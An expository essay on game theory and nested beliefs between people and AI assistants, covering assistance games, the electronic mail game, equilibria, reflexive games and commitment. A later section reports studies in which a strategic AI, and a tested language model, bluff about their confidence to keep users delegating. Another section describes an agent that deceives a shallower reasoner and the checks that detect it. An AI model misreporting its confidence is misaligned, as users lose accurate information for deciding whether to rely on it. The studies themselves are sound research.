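This is the *rational speech act* model, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012 to explain how people infer more than a speaker's words literally mean. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), by Jaime Fisac and colleagues, applies the same reasoning to *assistance games*, in which a person and a robot share a goal but only the person knows what it is. The person acts *pedagogically*, choosing actions that reveal the goal. The robot interprets those actions *pragmatically*, taking into account that she is trying to reveal it.

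*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) presents an algorithm that directly computes the pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium for a class of assistance games, and reports that the reasoning converges in a single round. The drafts example shows how this can happen. If the user always chose the clearest phrase, she would say "charts" whenever she wanted the charts, so "summary" could only mean the plain draft. A literal listener would never give the plain draft a probability above 1/2, whichever phrase she used. The paper derives a similar limit for robots that do not account for the person's teaching. With the equilibrium strategy, the person can convey and achieve any goal, whatever the robot believed at the start. The paper therefore considers the robot *corrigible*, or open to correction.

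Simulations also suggest that one side's adjustment can bring most of the gain. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) trained artificial learners on demonstrations from artificial teachers and gave them a combined score for inferring the goal and reaching it. With 100 demonstrations per goal, a literal learner with a naive teacher scored 0.15. A pragmatic learner scored 0.52 with a naive teacher and 0.62 with a pedagogical one.

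These gains depend on the person choosing her words or actions with the listener in mind. Suppose the user has forgotten about the charts and would call either draft "the one with the summary". The literal listener's estimate of 1/2 is then correct, and every further round makes the estimate worse. An assistant that estimated the probability at 1/2 would probably ask which draft she meant. At 5/6, it might open the plain draft without asking, and it would be wrong half the time.

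Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proved in 2019 that, when a person and a robot share a goal, it is safer for the robot to read the person literally. Their argument starts with a literal person and a robot that best-responds to her. If she begins to teach, she does so because it improves their shared result, so they do no worse than before even if the robot still reads her literally. If the robot instead assumes she is teaching while she stays literal, it abandons its best response to her, so the result can't improve and may get worse. An extra layer can therefore make the result worse even in full cooperation, because it relies on a further assumption about the person.

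### When no step is the last

In the audit, extra layers don't bring the AI closer to a settled answer, because the choices repeat every four steps. If the reasoning again starts from an honest employee, an AI that reasons to depth 1, 5 or 9 never audits, while one that reasons to depth 3, 7 or 11 audits everything.

More depth can also make the result worse. Against an employee who stops at depth 2 and pads, an AI at depth 3 audits, and the owner loses 10. An AI at depth 5 predicts that she foresaw an audit, so it doesn't audit her, and the owner loses 50. To respond correctly, the AI must be exactly one level deeper than she is, or a multiple of four levels beyond that.

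Weinstein and Yildiz (2006), in *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty*, show that this kind of trouble is ruled out if, when a player's expectation of the others' actions changes by some amount, her best response changes by at most *b* times that amount, where *b* is less than 1. Then anyone who knows only her beliefs up to order *k* can work out her equilibrium action with an error of at most *b*^*k* × *D*, where *D* is the largest possible difference between two of a player's equilibrium actions.

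The proof works up one order at a time. A change in her beliefs above order *k* is a change in what she thinks the others believe above order *k* − 1. If such a change in the others' beliefs can move their actions by at most some amount, her best response moves by at most *b* times that amount. Each additional order therefore shrinks the effect by the same factor.

Their main example has two firms selling the same product. The price is θ minus the total amount the firms supply, where θ is the strength of demand, which is uncertain. Production costs nothing. A firm's best supply is half its estimate of θ, minus half of what it expects the other firm to supply. But the other firm is making the same calculation. Substituting one calculation into the other again and again gives

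*q* = *E*₁/2 − *E*₂/4 + *E*₃/8 − *E*₄/16 + …

Here *E*₁ is the firm's estimate of θ, *E*₂ is its estimate of the other firm's estimate, *E*₃ is its estimate of the other firm's estimate of its own estimate, and so on. If all these estimates are 0.9, the firm supplies 0.3. Lowering only *E*₃ to 0.6 reduces its supply by 0.0375. Lowering only *E*₁₀ to 0.6 instead changes its supply by about 0.0003.

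The number of orders that matter depends on *b*. For the woman and the car dispatcher, *b* is one half, so five reactions shrink an initial error to about 3% of its size. In the guessing game, *b* is two-thirds, and the same reduction takes about nine reactions. Weinstein and Yildiz warn that the required number of orders may be too high to be useful in practice.

If players react by more than the change they expect, distant orders can matter more than near ones. A forecaster who gets those orders wrong may be badly wrong about what people do, and nobody can measure a person's tenth-order beliefs precisely. The audit fails the condition because a slight change in expectations can reverse a choice. The game with two shared folders also fails it, because the condition guarantees a single equilibrium and that game has three. But a game can fail the condition and still settle. In the drafts example,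 the steps (1/4, 1/12, 1/24) keep shrinking, though not by a constant factor.

### The electronic mail game

In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) showed that very high orders of belief can determine the outcome. In a version of his game, a person and an AI assistant each control one of two switches that move a website to its new version. If the new version is ready and both switch, each gains 10. A player who switches alone, or before the new version is ready, loses 20. A player who stays with the old version gains and loses nothing.

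The new version is ready less than half the time, and only the person learns whether it is. If it is ready, her computer automatically sends the assistant a message, the assistant's computer sends back a confirmation, hers confirms that confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each side sees only how many messages have reached it.

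An assistant that receives no message stays put, because the version is almost certainly not ready. A person who knows the version is ready but has received no confirmation can't tell whether her message or the assistant's reply got lost. Her message is slightly more likely to be the one that got lost (50.25%), because a reply can get lost only if her message arrived. If her message got lost, the assistant is staying put. Switching would therefore lose her about 5 on average even if the assistant always switched after receiving a message, so she stays put too.

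An assistant that has received exactly one message faces the same odds. Its confirmation probably got lost, and if so, the person is in the position just described and won't switch. The same argument applies to every higher number of messages, so two players who follow it all the way never switch, even after a hundred messages, which is about the average length of the exchange. By then each side knows that the other knows, through dozens of layers, that the version is ready. If this were common knowledge, switching together would be an equilibrium and would earn them 10 each.

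*Faulty Communication* found that the problem persists with more realistic message timing and with more than two players, and may persist when players can choose whether to communicate. Weinstein and Yildiz proved a general form of it, which Germano, Weinstein and Zuazo-Garin describe in *Uncertain rationality, depth of reasoning and robustness in games with incomplete information*. If a player's beliefs leave her with several reasonable actions, there are always very similar beliefs that leave her with only one.

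Players who stop reasoning early can avoid this problem. Suppose the person expects an assistant that doesn't reason about her and switches as soon as it receives a message. Her best response is to switch once she has received one confirmation. An assistant that expects this from her switches once it has received two messages. They both switch if the first three messages arrive, which happens 97% of the time. Each further step of reasoning makes a player wait for one more message, and only players who never stop reasoning wait forever. In this game, unlike in the audit, limiting the depth of reasoning is itself a benefit.

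### Two systems that model people modelling them

An AI working with people might need only two levels if people think only a step or two ahead. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in a version of Overcooked, a cooking game that researchers often use to study teamwork. Two players have to make one of three salads, but they can't discuss which one to make, and each must contribute an ingredient from their own side of the kitchen. This is the same problem as the two shared folders, except that each player can watch the other and change course.

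The researchers started with level-0 players that follow fixed policies and trained a set of level-1 partners to adapt to them. They then froze the level-1 partners and trained a level-2 agent to work with those partners. The level-1 partners learned to wait, settling on a salad after their level-0 teammate in 85.5% of episodes. Because its partners waited, the level-2 agent learned to lead. It settled first in 79.6% of episodes, and its partner followed in 84% of those. Agents that had trained only with fixed partners settled first in 23% to 46% of episodes, which led to deadlocks.

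The level-2 agent succeeded 82% of the time with new adaptive partners, compared with 63% for the same design without nested training. Nested training also raised the success rates of five rival designs, from a range of 35% to 56% to a range of 68% to 92%. Three of them then did better than the researchers' own design, so the advantage seems to come mainly from the order of training.

When two agents adapted to each other during training, they succeeded 100% of the time with their training partners but only 18.75% of the time with new ones, apparently because each pair had developed private signals. In nested training, the partner is frozen and can't help to invent a private code. Agents trained this way had success rates between 4.9 and 27.7 percentage points lower with new partners than with their training partners.

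Biswas and colleagues then had 25 people play two rounds of five episodes with the level-2 agent and two with PACE, the strongest rival under ordinary training. The teams delivered a salad in 79.6% of episodes with the level-2 agent and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). Success tended to rise over a round with the level-2 agent but stayed flat with PACE. People rated the level-2 agent as more adaptive (4.42 against 2.56) and felt less time pressure with it. They also rated it as more proactive, but not by a statistically significant margin. Unlike the simulations, the human study doesn't separate the effect of nesting from other differences between the two agents. The researchers have not yet modelled partners at level 3 or above, and they have tested the method only on fully cooperative tasks, where a partner who thinks further ahead has no reason to take advantage of the other.

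*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) used second-order beliefs for a different purpose, to correct a person's mistaken beliefs about what an AI knows. In the experiment, people taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. For example, red cards might go in one bin, blue cards in the other, and green cards in either. The teacher placed one card at a time, and after each card the learner said something about what it believed.

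The second-order learner kept a model of what the teacher thought the learner knew. The model allowed for two common habits that can make teachers forget to rule out alternative rules. They concentrate on cards that resemble the rule, and they expect the learner's replies to be about the rule they have in mind. When the teacher's choice of cards suggested she had made this mistake, the learner told her which rule she seemed to be teaching and named another that was still possible.

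Callaghan and colleagues compared the second-order model with two learners that did not model the teacher. To keep the amount of feedback similar, these learners could also make two statements at once, but only about their own uncertainty. One did so whenever the second-order model would have, and the other did so at random times. The researchers analysed results from 30 of the 35 people they recruited, excluding three who misunderstood the task and two whose software failed.

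After the learner made two statements, people chose more informative cards for the second-order learner than for either of the others. After one statement, they chose more informative cards for it than for the learner with random timing, but the study reports no significant difference between it and the learner that copied its timing. Both the timing and the content of its statements therefore seem to have helped. People also rated the second-order learner's feedback as more useful (3.62, compared with 3.14 for each of the others).

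Better cards did not clearly make the teaching more efficient. The study found no significant difference in how many unnecessary cards people placed after the learner had worked out the rule, how long they thought about each card, or how long the sessions lasted. There was weak evidence that people needed fewer cards before they successfully ended a session. They were no more confident in the second-order learner and didn't find it more pleasant to teach, and many said the learners were equally easy to teach or impossible to tell apart. Callaghan and colleagues suggest that the task was too simple, which is plausible, since many people worked out a good way to teach regardless of what the learner did. The experiment shows that a model of someone's second-order beliefs can improve what that person does next, but not that the improvement justifies the computing time. The researchers used the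 interactive POMDP only to track beliefs and didn't solve it for the best plan, which would have taken the most computation.

### Exploiting a player who stops early

In a competitive game, the other side can exploit a fixed depth. Early chess programs planned against a perfect opponent. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) recounts how researchers came to see that real players have limits, and that a program that accounts for those limits can do better than one that assumes perfect play. A person who knows where an AI stops reasoning has the same advantage. For example, an employee who learns that the auditing AI reasons to depth 5 can pad every claim and gain 50 each time.

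An agent at a fixed level can't guard against this just by reasoning more carefully, because it has no model of anyone at its own level or above. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge that their agents could fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. An agent that modelled every possible opponent would have to model opponents who are modelling it. This creates a problem of self-reference much like the one that prevents any program from determining, for every program, whether it will halt.

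In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) simulated what an opponent can do when it reasons more levels deep than the other player. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way, and if it refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver believes that the sender either makes offers at random or tries to keep as much as possible without reasoning about the receiver. Refusing low offers pushes the second kind of sender to offer more but has no effect on a random sender, so the receiver does best to accept every offer from a random one.

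A sender that reasons one level deeper can take advantage of this. It opens with a generous offer, which a sender trying to keep money would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. Because a random sender is equally likely to make any offer, a run of low ones is never evidence against that conclusion. The sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's preferences. The receiver updated its beliefs correctly throughout, but it could not consider the true explanation.

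A receiver can still notice that something is wrong without understanding what. Alon and colleagues gave it two checks. One compares the pattern of offers with simulated offers from each kind of sender the receiver knows about, using a file-compression program to detect suspicious regularity. The other tests whether the receiver's total earnings are within the range it should expect. If no known kind of sender passes both checks, the receiver refuses every later offer, which hurts both sides. The sender can simulate the receiver, so it foresees the refusals and behaves better to avoid them, which narrows the gap between their earnings.

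The defence has its own drawbacks. With strict settings, the receiver often mistakes a truly random sender for a deceiver and loses money by refusing its offers. Against one of the deceptive senders, some settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half compared with having no checks. With loose settings, the sender can simulate the checks and vary its offers just enough to pass as random.

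Adding more levels does not always help either. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mind Your Theory* that choosing the right depth is a separate skill from reasoning correctly at a given depth. Citing cognitive science research, they say shallow models are often enough for cooperation, while deeper ones help in competition. An agent that stays shallow may miss a partner's bad intentions, but one that reasons deeply about a cooperative partner may see harm that nobody intends. They also found that common tests of social reasoning hardly measure this choice, because GPT-4o could almost always tell from a question how many layers of belief it required. An agent dealing with a person who is padding her expenses gets no such hint.

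## Can every level of belief be settled at once?

An AI that solves for an equilibrium doesn't have to choose how many levels of belief to work through, such as what the employee thinks and what she thinks the AI thinks. It looks for a pair of forecasts that stay correct when both sides know them and respond to them. If such a pair exists, every level of belief repeats the same two numbers, so going one level further can't change the answer.

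### Solving the audit game

Let *p* be the probability that the employee pads her claim and *a* the probability that the AI audits it. An audit costs the owner 10 whether or not the claim is padded, and skipping it costs 50*p* on average. The AI should therefore audit if *p* is above 1/5 and skip the audit if *p* is below 1/5. At 1/5, both choices cost the same. Padding brings the employee −100*a* + 50(1 − *a*), or 50 − 150*a*, on average, while honesty brings her 0. She should therefore pad if *a* is below 1/3 and be honest if *a* is above 1/3. At 1/3, she is indifferent.

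Neither side can gain by changing only when she pads with probability 1/5 and the AI audits with probability 1/3. If she padded 30% of the time, for example, the AI would audit every claim, and she would stop padding. At 1/5 and 1/3, she gains nothing on average, the owner loses 10 per claim, and two claims in 15 contain padding that nobody finds.

Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs. If the employer doubled her loss for getting caught to 200, she would still pad one claim in five, because that rate leaves the AI indifferent between auditing and not auditing. Only the audit rate would change, falling from 1/3 to 1/5. To reduce padding, the employer would have to make audits cheaper. At a cost of 5 per audit, she would pad one claim in ten.

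A weakness of this solution is that if the AI expects padding at a rate of exactly 1/5, it does equally well by auditing every claim or none, so it has no reason to audit a third of them. One answer, given by the economist John Harsanyi in 1973, is that nobody has to randomise if the two sides are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs. Suppose padding is worth from 49 to 51, depending on the employee, and an audit costs from 9 to 11, depending on how busy the accounts office is. Each side knows only its own figure. In equilibrium, the 19.3% of employees who value padding most pad their claims, and the AI audits whenever an audit is cheap enough, which happens 33.6% of the time. Almost everyone now has a clear preference, but the other side still can't predict the choice. As the ranges narrow, the two rates approach 1/5 and 1/3.

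### Why a consistent pair always exists

Suppose a forecast *x*, between 0 and 1, leads people to act in a way that makes the true probability *f*(*x*), and that *f* has no jumps. At *x* = 0, the true probability can't be below the forecast, and at *x* = 1 it can't be above it. The forecast and the true probability must therefore be equal at some value of *x*, which is called a fixed point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to several probabilities at once.

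In the audit game, the AI's best response jumps from auditing nothing to auditing everything as *p* passes 1/5. At exactly 1/5, every audit rate is a best response, and including all of them fills the gap. In 1941, the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani proved a theorem for rules of this kind, which can assign more than one response to a point.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, applied Kakutani's theorem to games in a proof of less than a page. One combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself. Kakutani's theorem guarantees one if two conditions hold. First, any mixture of two best responses must also be a best response, which is true because the mixture earns the same as either of them. Second, if a sequence of strategies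 and the best responses to them approach a limit, the limiting response must be a best response to the limiting strategies. This holds because expected payoffs change continuously with the probabilities in the players' strategies.

Every game with finitely many players and actions therefore has at least one equilibrium, as long as players can randomise. Without randomising, the audit game has only four separate outcomes, with nothing between them where a fixed point could lie. A game with infinitely many actions may have no equilibrium. For example, if two people each name a whole number and the higher one wins, a player who isn't winning could always do better by naming a higher number. Nash's proof doesn't show how to find an equilibrium or how many there are.

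### One label for a whole chain of beliefs

So far, both sides have known the whole payoff table. In a real office, the AI wouldn't know how tempted a particular employee was, and she wouldn't know what information it had about her. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, Harsanyi (1967) wrote that the theory of such games had progressed slowly because of an "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations".

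Harsanyi solved this by giving each player a *type*, a label that covers what the player wants and believes. A lottery draws the types before the game starts. Each player sees only her own type, but all of them know the lottery's probabilities. In the expense office, half the employees might be tempted to pad their expenses, while the other half are scrupulous and never do. The AI may or may not have a warning about the employee on file.

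| | Warning on file | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Tempted employee** | 30% | 20% |
| **Scrupulous employee** | 10% | 40% |

A tempted employee puts the chance of a warning at 60% (30 out of 50), and a scrupulous one puts it at 20%. An AI with a warning on file puts the chance that the employee is tempted at 75%, and one without a warning puts it at 33%. These four numbers determine the second-order beliefs. For example, an AI with a warning thinks there is a 75% chance that the employee puts the probability of a warning at 60%, and a 25% chance that she puts it at 20%. The same numbers determine every higher order of belief, so there is no need to list those separately.

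The game now has an ordinary equilibrium. If a tempted employee pads 4/15 of the time, an AI that gets a warning expects padding with probability 3/4 × 4/15 = 1/5, which leaves it indifferent between auditing and not auditing. An AI that gets no warning expects padding only about 9% of the time and doesn't audit. The AI must audit 5/9 of the claims that come with a warning to make a tempted employee indifferent too, because 60% of 5/9 is 1/3. Harsanyi (1968) showed in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II* that an equilibrium of the game with the lottery is also a solution of the original game.

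This ends the regress by assuming a *common prior*, which means that everyone's beliefs come from the same table and people disagree only because they have seen different things. The assumption seems doubtful for a person and an AI. The AI's probabilities might come from thousands of past claims and the person's from office gossip, so there may be no single table that both could have started from. Harsanyi also extended his theory to players whose beliefs don't fit a single table.

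Mertens and Zamir (1985) showed in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information* that, under some technical conditions, types can represent every possible chain of beliefs. Their construction starts with all possible beliefs about the facts, then adds all possible joint beliefs about the facts and the other side's first-order beliefs, and continues upwards. It keeps only *coherent* chains, in which each level agrees with the levels below it. For example, if an AI puts the chance that the employee is tempted at 75%, its joint belief about whether she is tempted and what she believes must give the same chance. Each side must also believe that the other's chain is coherent. A complete chain then determines a belief about the other side's complete chain, so the chain can itself serve as the type and no further levels are needed.

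Mertens and Zamir also proved that a game with finitely many possible situations can approximate any game of this kind. But the approximation applies to beliefs and may not carry over to behaviour. In the electronic mail game, a difference in beliefs dozens of levels up was enough to stop both players from switching.

### What the players would have to know

The existence of an equilibrium doesn't give anyone a reason to play it. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) show that two players' *conjectures* form a Nash equilibrium if the players know the payoffs, know that they are both rational and know each other's conjectures. A player's conjecture is the set of probabilities she assigns to the other side's actions. Here "rational" means choosing the best action given one's beliefs, and "knowing" something means being certain of it.

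The audit game shows how the proof works. Suppose the AI expects padding with probability 30%, the employee expects an audit with probability 50%, and each knows what the other expects. The employee knows that a rational AI that expects 30% padding will audit, so she can't think the chance of an audit is only 50%. In general, a player can give the other side's action some probability only if she thinks that action is a best response to the other side's conjecture. So the AI can be unsure whether the employee will pad only if she expects an audit with probability exactly 1/3, and she can be unsure whether it will audit only if it expects padding with probability exactly 1/5. If either side were certain what the other would do, the reasoning would go round the original loop, so those conjectures fail too.

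On this view, the probabilities describe what each side expects the other to do. An employee may know that she will pad her claim, while the AI puts the chance at 20%.

With two players, the result doesn't require common knowledge. Each player has to know certain things about the other, but doesn't have to know that the other knows them. Aumann and Brandenburger had both written that game theory rests on common knowledge of the game, which they say no longer seems right to them. With three or more players, the theorem also needs a common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures. Otherwise, if a human manager also reviewed the claims, she and the AI might have different conjectures about the employee. Aumann and Brandenburger give examples in which everyone knows the conjectures up to some high but finite order and the conjectures still don't form an equilibrium.

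The hardest condition to meet is knowing what the other side expects. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a woman buying a car. The salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she knows them too, so she knows what he expects of her. An employee could be in the same position if her employer published the padding rate that the AI relies on. The AI would need similar information about what she expects, perhaps from a survey. The students in the previous guessing-game experiment who expected ChatGPT and Claude to play the equilibrium had no such information, and they were wrong. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so players can also reach an equilibrium by accident.

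If the players don't know each other's conjectures, much less follows. Two papers from 1984, Bernheim's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* and Pearce's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, examined what players can work out from each other's rationality. *Rationalizability and correlated equilibria* defines rationalizability in steps. A strategy is justifiable if it is a best response to some belief about the other side. It is *rationalizable* if that belief allows only for strategies the other side can justify with beliefs that also allow only for justifiable strategies, and so on. Rationalizable strategies are the ones that remain possible when the players' rationality is common knowledge.

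In the guessing game, two-thirds of the average can't be more than 66.7, so no higher guess is ever best. If everyone knows this, no guess above 44.4 can be best, then none above 29.6, and so on until only 0 is left. Real groups guess much higher, so shared confidence in everyone's rationality must break down after a few steps.

In the audit game, rationalizability rules out none of the choices. Each choice in the original loop is a best response to another choice in the loop, so an endless chain of reasonable beliefs can support any of them. An AI that knows only that employees are rational therefore has no reason to expect padding 20% of the time rather than always or never. It needs evidence of what they expect, which it might get from repeated play.

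### When there are several equilibria

The game with two shared folders has a different problem because it has too many equilibria. The person may look in Reports while the assistant saves to Drafts, even if both reasoned perfectly. Bicchieri (1988), in *Strategic behavior and counterfactuals*, argues that when a game has several equilibria, a player can rationally hold any of several beliefs, so she can't be certain which of them the others think she holds. A theory then has to explain how players form their beliefs. In Bicchieri's model, their beliefs would converge if they all reasoned in the same way about what would follow from unexpected moves.

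The economist Thomas Schelling offered a partial answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone if the two couldn't arrange a place. Most chose Grand Central Station. Any other place would have worked as well if both had chosen it, but the station stood out, and people expected it to stand out to others. Schelling called such a choice a *focal point*.

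A focal point helps only if it is the same for both sides. The person might look in Reports because the document is a report, while the assistant uses Drafts because it comes first alphabetically. An assistant trained on a lot of human writing may share many of her associations, but it can learn that she always uses Reports only by seeing her do so. Focal points don't help with the audit, because the AI could exploit an employee who made the obvious choice.

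### Phantom players

Novikov and Chkhartishvili developed another way of describing beliefs about beliefs, based on the work of the mathematical psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre. In *Reflexive models of decision-making* (2004), they object that most kinds of equilibrium require common knowledge of the game. In their *reflexive games*, players can have different beliefs about the facts and about each other's beliefs. A player who exists only in someone's beliefs is a *phantom agent*. In an *informational equilibrium*, every player, real or phantom, best-responds to what that player expects the others to do.

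In the example of the woman and the car dispatcher, she comes down six minutes late plus half of the lateness she expects from the car, and the dispatcher sends the car half as late as it expects her to be. Suppose the dispatcher wrongly thinks that her fixed delay is three minutes, and believes that she and it agree about this. It then expects her to come down four minutes late, so it sends the car two minutes late. She knows about the mistake, so she expects the car two minutes late and comes down seven minutes late.

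Novikov and Chkhartishvili (2005), in *Stability of information equilibrium in reflexive games*, call such an equilibrium stable if every player, including the phantoms, observes the result they expected. This one isn't stable, because the dispatcher expected the woman after four minutes and she came after seven. *The Incentive-Targeting Problem in a Reflexive Game with a Point-Type Awareness Structure* finds that when best responses are linear, as they are here, an informational equilibrium resembles a Nash equilibrium among players on a network. It also derives conditions under which the informational equilibrium is unique. Novikov (2014), in *Graph of a Reflexive Game and Bélles-léttres*, draws these structures as graphs and uses them to describe fictional characters' beliefs about each other.

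By this definition, a stable outcome can depend on a mistake. Suppose the employee wrongly believes that the AI has orders to audit every claim, and nobody tells employees when an honest claim passes an audit. She files an honest claim and gets the 0 she expected. An AI that knows about her mistake skips the audit, and the owner loses nothing. Neither side sees anything surprising, although she would pad her claim if she knew the truth. So a prediction loop can settle on an outcome that isn't a Nash equilibrium, as long as nothing corrects the mistaken belief.

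If everyone's beliefs came from a common prior, a single table that gave the true situation some probability, nobody could be certain of something false. Types without a common prior can describe the same mistakes as reflexive games, so the two approaches overlap a good deal. The main difference is that types handle degrees of uncertainty well, while the simplest reflexive games treat each belief as a single definite value, which makes it possible to draw a chain of mistaken beliefs with only a few players. *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information* (Kets, 2014) extends Harsanyi's types, which treat players as if they reasoned to infinite depth, to players who stop after finitely many steps.

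### How people represent common knowledge

Nobody can think through an infinite list of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* describes the infinite hierarchy as the standard analysis, but also lists weaker versions that philosophers and economists have proposed for cases where strict common knowledge seems impossible.

De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, suggest that people use a shortcut. When two people openly witness something together, each senses that it is "out there" and can work out particular layers of belief from that sense when needed. A sentence that refers to itself, such as "we both saw the crash, and we both know that this whole sentence is true", can express the same idea. Like an equilibrium, this replaces an endless list of beliefs with a single condition.

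In the first of two studies, 60 people read stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. In one public version, both saw a car crash while they were talking in their garden. In one private version, Sally's roommate told her about the crash and said that Edward had seen it. Participants rated how certain they were that Edward held various beliefs. When the event was public, their average certainty was 87.7% for his belief that the crash had happened, 76.2% for a belief with two layers ("Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash"), and 72.5% for one with six. Their certainty about nested beliefs was much lower in the private versions.

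The researchers then showed participants a sentence with 18 layers, which nobody could follow, and asked whether Edward would be justified in believing it. When the event was public, 63.3% said yes, compared with 23.3% when only one character knew about the other. In the second study, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards and a coffee spill. The 18-layer belief was accepted by 89.5% when the guards could see each other and by 17.5% when neither could see the other.

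People also made mistakes. When the guards couldn't see each other, participants rated their certainty in the nested beliefs at 30% to 36%, although nothing supported those beliefs. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake when designing the second study, and the third caught it.

The studies asked people to judge fictional characters, so they don't show that people rely on the shortcut when they make their own choices. But De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were more willing to coordinate after a public signal than after a series of private messages. This suggests a way around the electronic mail game. If the person and the assistant could both see a shared screen announcing that the new version was ready, that could settle every level of belief at once, which even a hundred confirmations could not. She would have to believe that the assistant was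 watching the screen and knew that she was too, and none of these experiments tested whether people believe this of an AI.

### Solving for trust and stated confidence together

A user often has to decide whether to rely on an AI that tells her how confident it is. If the AI benefits when she relies on it, its report depends on how she will react, and her reaction depends on what she thinks the report means. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) solve for the report and the reaction at once.

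In each of two rounds, the user can do a task herself or pay the AI to try it. Suppose success is worth 100 to her, the effort of doing the task herself is equivalent to losing 40, and the AI's fee is 10. She gets 60 if she does it herself. If the AI has a chance *ρ* of success, delegating gets her 100*ρ* − 10 on average, so she should delegate only if *ρ* is above 70%. The AI knows whether the task is easy or hard for it, and reports high or low confidence. Its type, in Harsanyi's sense, consists of how able it is and whether it is honest or strategic. A strategic AI cares only about its fees, which it receives even when it fails. The user learns whether the AI would have succeeded only if she delegates.

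Honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user expected even strategic AIs to be honest, she would blame bad luck when a report of high confidence was followed by failure. The AI would then face no penalty for bluffing, so it would bluff. If its reputation could survive a failure even when she expected it to bluff, it would always report high confidence.

When a failure could lose the AI the user's trust and the AI cares enough about the next fee, the equilibrium resembles the one in the audit game. The AI bluffs on some hard tasks, typically just often enough that one failure leaves the user indifferent about hiring it again. She then forgives the failure with a probability that leaves the AI indifferent about bluffing. Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of success on a hard task and values a fee now at 0.4 times a fee in the next round. If she forgives half of all failures, a bluff brings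 0.4 now and a 60% chance of the next fee, for a total of 1. Admitting low confidence brings nothing now but guarantees the next fee, which is also worth 1. Making the AI more patient changes how often she forgives it but not how often it bluffs, just as a harsher penalty in the audit game changes the audit rate but not the padding rate.

The game can have several equilibria. Arghal and colleagues leave out those whose last round could be replaced by another equilibrium that is better for both sides. In some of the remaining equilibria, an AI hides its confidence on easy tasks, but only if the user thinks honest AIs are a minority.

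The researchers then had a language model play the AI's part in 100 versions of the game, which varied the user's beliefs and how much the future counted for the AI. They calculated the user's choices as the best ones given her beliefs. The model had access to its true chance of success, so it did not have to estimate its own ability. It reported high confidence on 98.3% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones.

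Where the only equilibrium was to bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed only 71.6% of the time. When its expectations favoured one report, it chose that report in 95.2% of cases. But it predicted that the user would accept a high report only 67.8% of the time, when she always would, and it underestimated how safe its reputation was. The model therefore did not meet one of Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions, which is knowing what the other side expects and how it will act on those expectations.

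Arghal and colleagues also tested the model on real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances of being right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82.2% and its accuracy was 72.6%. The game's incentives doubled this gap from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. They also made its confidence a weaker guide to which answers were right, as the difference between its average confidence in right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9.

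Using the AI's reports from the first experiment, the researchers calculated that a user who took those reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest AI. If she knew exactly how often the AI bluffed, she could avoid 29% of that loss. The other 71% would remain because the same high report can come from an easy task or a hard one, so the reports no longer contain the information she would need to tell them apart.

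## Does the loop end if one side commits first or can be inspected?

In an equilibrium, both sides have consistent expectations, but each still has to guess what the other expects. A more direct way out of the loop is for one side to commit to a strategy first and let the other see it. The second side can then respond without predicting anything, and the first side only has to predict that response.

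Game theorists call this *commitment*, and they call a game with commitment a *Stackelberg game*, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it in 1934. The side that commits is the *leader*, and the other is the *follower*. The standard example is two competing firms, like those in the earlier example. When both firms know that demand is 0.9, each supplies 0.3 and earns 0.09. If one commits to supplying 0.45, the other's best response is to supply 0.225, and the leader earns about 0.101 and the follower about 0.051.

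Once the follower has settled on 0.225, however, the leader would earn more by cutting its own supply to about 0.34. A follower who expected this would supply more than 0.225. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) therefore requires that the leader can't go back on the commitment and that the follower sees it before moving. Merely stating a plan is not enough if the leader would gain by dropping it.

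A statement can be enough to end the loop when the two sides want the same thing, as in the game with two shared folders, but the audit requires something stronger. If the assistant in the folder game could tell the person that it will save the draft in Reports, and she believed it, it would have no reason to save the draft anywhere else.

### A published audit rate

Suppose the employer publishes a rule that the AI will audit a random 34% of claims. Padding a claim then gains the employee 50 with probability 66% and loses her 100 with probability 34%, an average loss of 1, so she does better by being honest. The employer pays only for the audits, which cost an average of 3.4 per claim, compared with 10 in the equilibrium without commitment. Lowering the audit rate towards one in three brings that cost down towards 3.3, but just below one in three she pads every claim and the employer's average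 loss jumps to almost 37.

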